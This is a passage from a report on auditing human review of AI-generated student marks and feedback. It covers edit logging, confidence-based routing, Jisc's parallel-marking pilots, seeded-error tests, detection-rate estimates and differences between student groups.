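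The log should record changes of judgement separately from changes of wording. FeedbackWriter does this by giving each rubric judgement its own checkbox, whereas CoGrader's adjustment rate combines scores with comments. The checkbox can still miss a change of judgement, since an assistant could leave an item marked as met but write that something is missing. Staff would have to read some of the comments to find such cases.

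Some wording edits are also evidence that the reviewer read the work. One assistant in Lu and colleagues' study added "What kind of substitutes are they?" for a student who wrote "substitutes" when the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The assistant must have noticed the student's wording, or at least the AI system's account of it. Other assistants shortened "marginal benefit" to "MB", which they could have done without looking at the essay. Counting edits would give both changes equal weight.

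### Logging also monitors the educator

A log of every click is also a record of an employee's work. FeedbackWriter recorded all the assistants' actions. The assistants could decline to share their data with the researchers, and none did, but they would have used the tool either way because the course had adopted it.

It is unclear how such monitoring affects how educators review AI recommendations. If a department queries every approval made in under a minute, some reviewers may read more carefully, while others may just keep each script open for more than a minute without reading it. A target for edits could encourage reviewers to make unnecessary changes to good comments. Longer review times or more edits would not by themselves show that review had improved, but the department could compare detection rates before and after it introduced the rule.

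Monitoring can also be unfair to some reviewers. Someone who prints scripts because she finds long texts hard to read on screen may appear to approve them unread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how much time reviewers spend, but also looking at individual cases and making sure reviewers have enough time and authority. If the log shows 72 seconds on every script, the department should check how many scripts it assigned and how many hours it paid for before blaming the reviewer.

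## Auditing review in daily use

In an experiment, researchers choose which recommendations a reviewer sees, how much time she has and which errors she meets. They have much less control in a working course, where the software may hide most of the recommendations from her and deadlines may cut her reading short. Any of these conditions can change an audit's figures even if she is as careful as ever.

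### Confidence routing

Pensieve Grader labels each mark as high, medium or low confidence, which lets instructors review only the less certain ones. According to Yang and colleagues, 95.4% of the high-confidence marks were accurate, so about one in 20 was wrong. Accuracy ranged from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry.

Suppose the course with 1,000 scripts automatically accepts 800 high-confidence marks, 4.6% of which are wrong. A reviewer reads the other 200 scripts, corrects 50 errors and changes no correct marks.

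| | Marks she reviews | Marks accepted automatically | All marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Override rate | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 79% | 0% | 50% |

The 79% fairly describes the reviewer's work, but half of the students with a wrong recommendation still get a wrong mark. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only 63 of the 100 errors.

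Yang and colleagues estimate the time saved by assuming that instructors check all the lower-confidence marks and only the roughly 5% of high-confidence marks that are wrong. But an instructor can't tell which marks are wrong until she has checked them. If she reads a random 5% of the 800 high-confidence scripts, or 40 scripts, she can expect to find about two of the 37 errors. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they established which marks were accurate. If they used marks from instructors who had already seen the AI's marks, anchoring could have raised the 95.4% accuracy figure.

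### Setting the threshold

A confidence score helps decide which marks a teacher should check only if it reflects how often the AI system is right. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) report that models trained for grading gave confidence scores near 0.99 even to wrong marks. They rescaled the scores using answers that people had already marked, so that a score of 0.8 would mean the AI system was right about 80% of the time. Their software then accepts any mark whose confidence score is above a chosen threshold and sends the others to a teacher.

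On a set of engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 had these effects:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks accepted automatically | 90.3% | 44.6% |
| Marks sent to a teacher | 9.7% | 55.4% |
| Weighted kappa, accepted marks | 0.672 | 0.840 |
| Weighted kappa, marks sent to a teacher | 0.085 | 0.420 |

With the higher threshold, the accepted marks improved, but teachers would have had nearly six times as many marks to check. The marks sent to teachers also agreed better with the reference marks, apparently because they now included many that were right or nearly right. A teacher who checked just as carefully would probably override a smaller share of them. A course that changes its threshold therefore shouldn't compare override rates from before and after the change.

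A threshold doesn't guarantee good marks either. In one round on school science answers, the software accepted 43.2% of its marks, but the accepted marks had a weighted kappa of only 0.410, below the 0.80 that Raikote and colleagues treat as expert level.

They also simulated the teachers, using the reference marks as corrections, so every error sent for review was fixed. After each exam, the software readjusts its confidence scores using the marks it accepted automatically. That works in a simulation, where every answer has a reference mark, but in a real course nobody would have marked those scripts. Staff would have to re-mark some of them to find out whether the confidence scores were still reliable.

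*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) calls confidence estimation for large language models in this kind of grading "largely unexplored". Williamson warns that confidence measures don't necessarily reflect real-world accuracy. Routing some work to people and the rest to software can also mean that the two judge students by slightly different criteria.

The AI's mark can determine which answers get a human review. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), a person reviews answers with low AI scores, while higher scores may be accepted automatically if they pass a further check. This is because earlier studies found AI graders more likely to mark correct work wrong than to mark wrong work correct. Reviewing low scores protects students from harsh marks, but reviewers will rarely see answers that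 the AI marked too generously. Their overrides would therefore mostly raise marks, which could mislead staff into thinking the system is always too strict.

Staff can remedy both problems by mixing a random sample of automatically accepted marks into the reviewer's queue without telling her which they are. They should report the results for this sample separately, because it represents many more scripts than it contains.

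### Jisc's pilots of parallel marking

Routing by disagreement is an alternative that doesn't rely on the AI system's confidence. The University of Cambridge suggests that large gaps between AI and human marks could help identify work that needs another look. This requires a human mark that the AI has not influenced.

Jisc, a UK body that supports technology in colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback in 2025. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, 38 colleges and universities joined. Jisc set few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI was used to mark or give feedback.

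Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the risks that AI feedback would steer educators and that they would glance at it and click "next". Jisc attributes the second risk to more than laziness. Staff used the tools to reduce their workload, which gave them a reason to trust the output, and thorough checking would have used up the time they hoped to save.

Jisc considers "dual marking" one successful approach. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She can then give the AI system her notes on both the work and the feedback, which it uses to write a second draft. According to the release in FE News, parallel marking also builds human oversight into the process more effectively.

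The notes are evidence of what the educator thought before the AI could influence her, but they may not cover every criterion. Jisc recommends that she focus on the work's overall quality and standout features and leave the detailed analysis of the criteria to the AI. If she praises the argument in her notes but doesn't mention the referencing, the notes don't show whether she agreed with the AI's judgement of the referencing. The second draft will also match her notes partly because the AI used them. Course staff who want to measure agreement should therefore keep the first draft.

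Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, recommends comments that the educator has already given to similar work, without using a large language model. She then checks that each comment reflects her earlier judgement. If she made a mistake on the first few scripts, she may approve the same mistake on the rest, so her agreement with the tool would partly reflect her own earlier marking.

The published findings describe participants' experiences and do not include override or detection rates. Jisc believes that dual marking can preserve oversight and still save time, but Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that oversight may mean no time savings in the long run. A course that can't use parallel marking on every script could use it on a random 5% each week, which would also provide blind marks for an audit.

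### Workload, fatigue and deadlines

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. She has to read or write 85,000 words for one assignment. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone takes five hours. If her department expects AI to cut the reading time to 72 seconds an essay, she has one hour for all 50 and can read a fifth of each.

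Reviewer A's detection rate may also change during a session. She corrected 60 of the course's 100 errors, but she might have caught 40 of the 50 in the first half of the pile and only 20 of the 50 in the second. Her rate would then have fallen from 80% to 40%, which the 60% average doesn't show. Students in the second half would get a worse review, and if the pile were always sorted by surname, they would be the same students every time.

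It is unclear how quickly educators' detection of AI marking errors falls when they review for hours. A course can investigate this by shuffling the scripts, recording each script's position, and comparing detection early and late in the session. Shuffling is essential because if the software shows the lowest-confidence marks first, the override rate will probably fall during the session even if the reviewer never tires.

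Deadlines cause a similar problem over a term. Exam boards usually have to mark within a narrow window, as Williamson notes, and can't have every script marked twice. An audit in a quiet week may overestimate the quality of review in the last two days before results are due. Staff should draw the audit sample from the whole marking period, including its busiest days.

### Meeting a target for overrides

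A reviewer can meet a minimum override rate with trivial changes. Suppose the minimum is 5% and she has corrected 20 errors in 1,000 scripts, so she needs 30 more overrides. She can change 30 correct marks of 7 to 6, which is also within the tolerance. Her override rate rises from 2% to 5%, but she has not corrected any more errors. If any of those marks were on a grade boundary, she has also lowered a student's grade for no good reason.

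When reviewing feedback, she could meet the target by replacing "good" with "strong". Staff could discourage this by counting only changes that correct an error, but they would need reference marks to identify the errors. A department with reference marks can measure the detection rate directly and doesn't need the target.

### Differences between student groups

An average detection rate can hide students whose errors reviewers correct less often. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scripts come from students writing in a second language, and the AI system is wrong on 10% of scripts in both groups. Reviewer A's 60 corrections could break down like this:

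| | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 56 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 20% |
| Override rate | 7% | 2% |
| Marks still wrong | 24 (3%) | 16 (8%) |

The AI system was as accurate for second-language writers as for the larger group, but reviewers missed most of its errors for second-language writers. Someone who looked only at the override rates might therefore conclude that the system worked better for them.

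Small groups also need larger samples. Four corrections out of 20 give a 95% interval of about 8% to 42% for the detection rate. Staff can re-mark extra scripts from the smaller group, provided they give those scripts less weight in the average for the whole course. If reviewers mark anonymously, someone else should match scripts to student records after marking is finished.

The AI system's errors may also differ between groups. Williamson cites a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang in which the gap between GPT-4o's essay marks and human marks varied with students' predicted race or ethnicity. Reviewers could reduce or increase such differences. *Teacher Biases and AI*, the registered experiment mentioned earlier, includes a test of whether access to AI changes differences in marks associated with a student's name.

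AI marking errors can also differ between stronger and weaker students. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports on a study that gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT. The AI marks were fairly close to human marks on average, but they tended to be too high for weaker essays and too low for stronger ones. In one case, the AI and human marks differed by 40 out of 100. A course should therefore report error detection separately for weak, middling and strong work, and for marks that were too high and too low.

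### What appeals can reveal

Appeals reveal only errors that students contest. Suppose 100 marks are still wrong after review, 60 too high and 40 too low. Nobody appeals against a mark that is too high. If ten of the other 40 students appeal and six succeed, appeals have revealed six of the 100 errors.

Students who know the rules, or who can wait for a result, may be more likely to appeal. Appeals could also rise because a university has announced that it uses AI, even if its marking has improved. Successful appeals are still worth investigating, since they may lead staff to a question that the AI system misread on many other scripts.

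The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles university students' complaints in England and Wales, can't review academic judgement, but it can consider whether an academic made a judgement at all. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an MBA student who argued that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The Adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to an AI-detection tool. Wonkhe adds that the marker's account, and presumably the university's defence, will change once AI is formally part of the process.

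### One term's audit

To find out how many errors reviewers catch, staff have to look for errors in marks that nobody has questioned. Suppose a department's AI system makes 10,000 recommendations in a term, and staff collect the following results:

| What staff counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 250 (2.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations in a random sample of 300 | 24 (8%) |
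| Overrides that corrected a wrong recommendation | 200 |
| Seeded errors that reviewers corrected | 45 of 60 (75%) |

The 60 seeded errors, which staff placed among the real recommendations on purpose, are not included in the first two rows.

Staff should draw the 300 scripts from all 10,000 recommendations, including any that the department accepted automatically. They then mix in the 250 scripts with overrides, so that the independent experts who re-mark them can't tell which are which. The experts don't see the AI's mark or the reviewer's. An override counts as justified if the AI's mark was wrong and the reviewer's was right. At five minutes a script, the re-marking takes about 46 hours.

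If 8% of the sample is wrong, about 800 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers corrected 200 of them:

estimated detection rate = justified overrides / estimated wrong recommendations

= 200/800 = 25%

The 8% estimate has a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 11.6%, which means between 540 and 1,160 wrong recommendations. The detection rate is therefore between 200/1,160 and 200/540, or about 17% to 37%. This range allows only for chance in the sample of 300, not for mistakes by the experts.

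Staff could also estimate the detection rate from only the 24 wrong recommendations in the sample. If reviewers corrected six of them, the rate is again 25%, but the interval is wider, at about 12% to 45%. Checking all 250 overrides narrows the interval because it uses many more of the reviewers' corrections.

About 600 wrong recommendations are still in place. Reviewers also made 50 unjustified overrides, which may have made up to 50 correct marks wrong. Between 6% and 6.5% of the final marks are therefore wrong, compared with 8% without review. The false override rate is at most 50/9,200, or about 0.5%, so the main problem is missed errors.

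The audit doesn't identify most of the 600 students. If reviewers corrected six of the 24 errors in the sample, staff can fix the other 18. They should then look for a pattern. If 15 of the 18 concern the same question, they can re-mark that question for everyone. If there is no pattern, they face an issue Williamson raises, whether finding inappropriate marks in a sample requires re-marking all the work.

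### Why reviewers caught 75% of the seeded errors

The same reviewers caught an estimated 25% of the real errors and 75% of the seeded ones, most likely because the seeded errors were easier to spot. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the seeded errors (45 of 60 caught) runs from about 63% to 84%, well above the range for real errors.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors, such as full marks for a blank page, and 15% of subtle ones, such as two marks too many for a confident but shallow argument.

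| | Detection rate | Share of seeded errors | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 90% | 80% | 13% |
| Subtle errors | 15% | 20% | 87% |
| Overall detection rate | | 75% | 25% |

Both results can then be correct. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap between simple slips and errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules.

Other explanations are possible. Reviewers may have recognised the seeds, perhaps because the AI system's written justification didn't fit the altered mark. Staff may have placed all the seeds among low-confidence marks, which reviewers read more carefully. The experts who re-marked the sample may also have been too quick to call a recommendation wrong, which would make the 25% too low.

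The department should use the 25% figure as its estimate of the share of real errors that reviewers caught. The 75% catch rate for seeded errors is still useful because it shows that the reviewers weren't approving everything unread and that they can catch errors of that kind.

Better seeds would bring the two estimates closer together. Staff can reuse real errors from an earlier audit, keeping the AI system's original mark and justification. They can also sort errors into types, measure the detection rate for each type and weight the rates by how common each type is among real errors.

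### How many seeded errors to use

For a detection rate of *p*, the number of seeded errors needed for a given margin is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

If staff expect a detection rate of 80% and want a margin of ±10 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 seeded errors. A margin of ±5 points would take about 246. Staff who can't estimate the rate can use *p* = 0.5, which requires the most seeded errors, about 96 for a margin of ±10 points.

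Seeding errors takes much less work than finding the same number of real ones. With an AI error rate of 8%, experts would have to re-mark about 775 random scripts to find 62 errors, which would take nearly 65 hours.

The 62 seeds are enough to estimate an average for the department, but not to judge individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see about six. A reviewer who caught five of six would have an observed rate of 83%, with an interval from about 44% to 97%. If reviewers differ a lot, the formula also understates the uncertainty in the department's average, and testing more reviewers would help more than giving each one more seeds.

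### Tolerance and disagreement among the experts

The audit counted a recommendation as wrong if it differed from the expert's mark by more than one. A different tolerance could change the result completely, as in this example:

| Tolerance | Wrong in the sample of 300 | Estimated wrong in 10,000 | Justified overrides | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 150 | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
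| One mark | 24 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Two marks | 9 | 300 | 120 | 40% |

The reviewers did the same work in all three rows. With a tolerance of two marks, only large errors count, and reviewers find those more easily. With no tolerance, half the recommendations count as wrong, and an override counts as justified only if the reviewer entered exactly the expert's mark. The department should therefore choose the tolerance before anyone sees the results, based on how large an error must be to matter to a student.

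Experts can be wrong too, and a few mistakes can distort the estimated detection rate. Suppose that only 12 of the 300 recommendations were wrong and the expert found them all, but she also misjudged 12 of the 288 correct ones, or about 4%. She would report 24 errors, which implies about 800 over the term, when the true number was about 400. If the count of 200 justified overrides was correct, the real detection rate was 50%, not the estimated 25%.

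Two experts should therefore mark each script independently. They might agree that 15 recommendations are wrong and disagree about 18 more. Counting only the 15 gives an estimate of 500 wrong recommendations in the term and a detection rate of 40%. Counting all 33 gives 1,100 and about 18%. A third expert can settle the 18 cases, but the department should also publish the full range, since more than one mark may be legitimate for some of those essays.

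### Safeguards for seeding

No student should receive a seeded mark. Anonymised scripts from an earlier term are safest to use, because those students already have their results. If these would look out of place, staff can use a copy of a current script and have someone else mark the original in the normal way. The software should keep a list of the seeds and block the release of any results until staff have removed every seed. If the AI system learns from reviewers' corrections, as Raikote and colleagues' does, the seeds must also stay out of its training data.

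Seeding isn't suitable where students may see the AI's output before a reviewer does, as in the Washington state pilot. Misconduct flags and warnings of failure need even more care, because a false flag could start an investigation and a false warning could lead an adviser to phone a student. For these, staff should use invented or archived cases in a separate exercise.

Reviewers should know in advance that tests take place, what they are for and who will see the results, but not which scripts contain planted errors. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful. If the department plants errors all year, that extra care becomes part of its normal review, but if it runs one announced test in March, the result may not apply to April. Reviewers also need paid time for the extra scripts, and should see the errors they missed afterwards. Missing two planted errors out of six would be very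 weak evidence for disciplining a reviewer.

### Reading the measures together

Each of these patterns has more than one plausible explanation, and the last column suggests a check that would help to decide between them.

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most seeded errors but few real ones | The seeds are too easy; reviewers recognise them; the experts are too strict | Reuse real errors as seeds and add a second expert |
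| The override rate falls and the AI error rate stays the same | Reviewers check less; the remaining errors are subtler; giving reasons takes too long | Seed errors of the same difficulty before and after |
| The override rate and the AI error rate both fall | The AI system has improved; the work is easier; the experts' standards have moved towards the AI's | Have the experts re-mark some old scripts blind |
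| Reviewers override often, but few overrides are justified | The rubric is unclear; reviewers prefer their own standards; they have a target to meet | Code their reasons and check them against the rubric |
| Detection is high on reviewed marks but low overall | The AI system is overconfident; the threshold is too low | Re-mark a random sample of automatically accepted marks |
| Moderators agree more often after seeing the AI's marks | They share an anchor; the AI system helps them notice errors | Compare blind and sighted moderation with reference marks |
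| Review times are short and detection is high | The scripts are easy; the reviewers are experts; they read the work elsewhere | Seed subtler errors and ask reviewers how they work |
| One student group has a low override rate | The AI system is more accurate for that group; reviewers miss more of its errors | Re-mark extra scripts from that group |
| The audit finds many errors but there are few appeals | Most errors favour students; students can't or don't contest them | Count the errors that are too high and too low separately |
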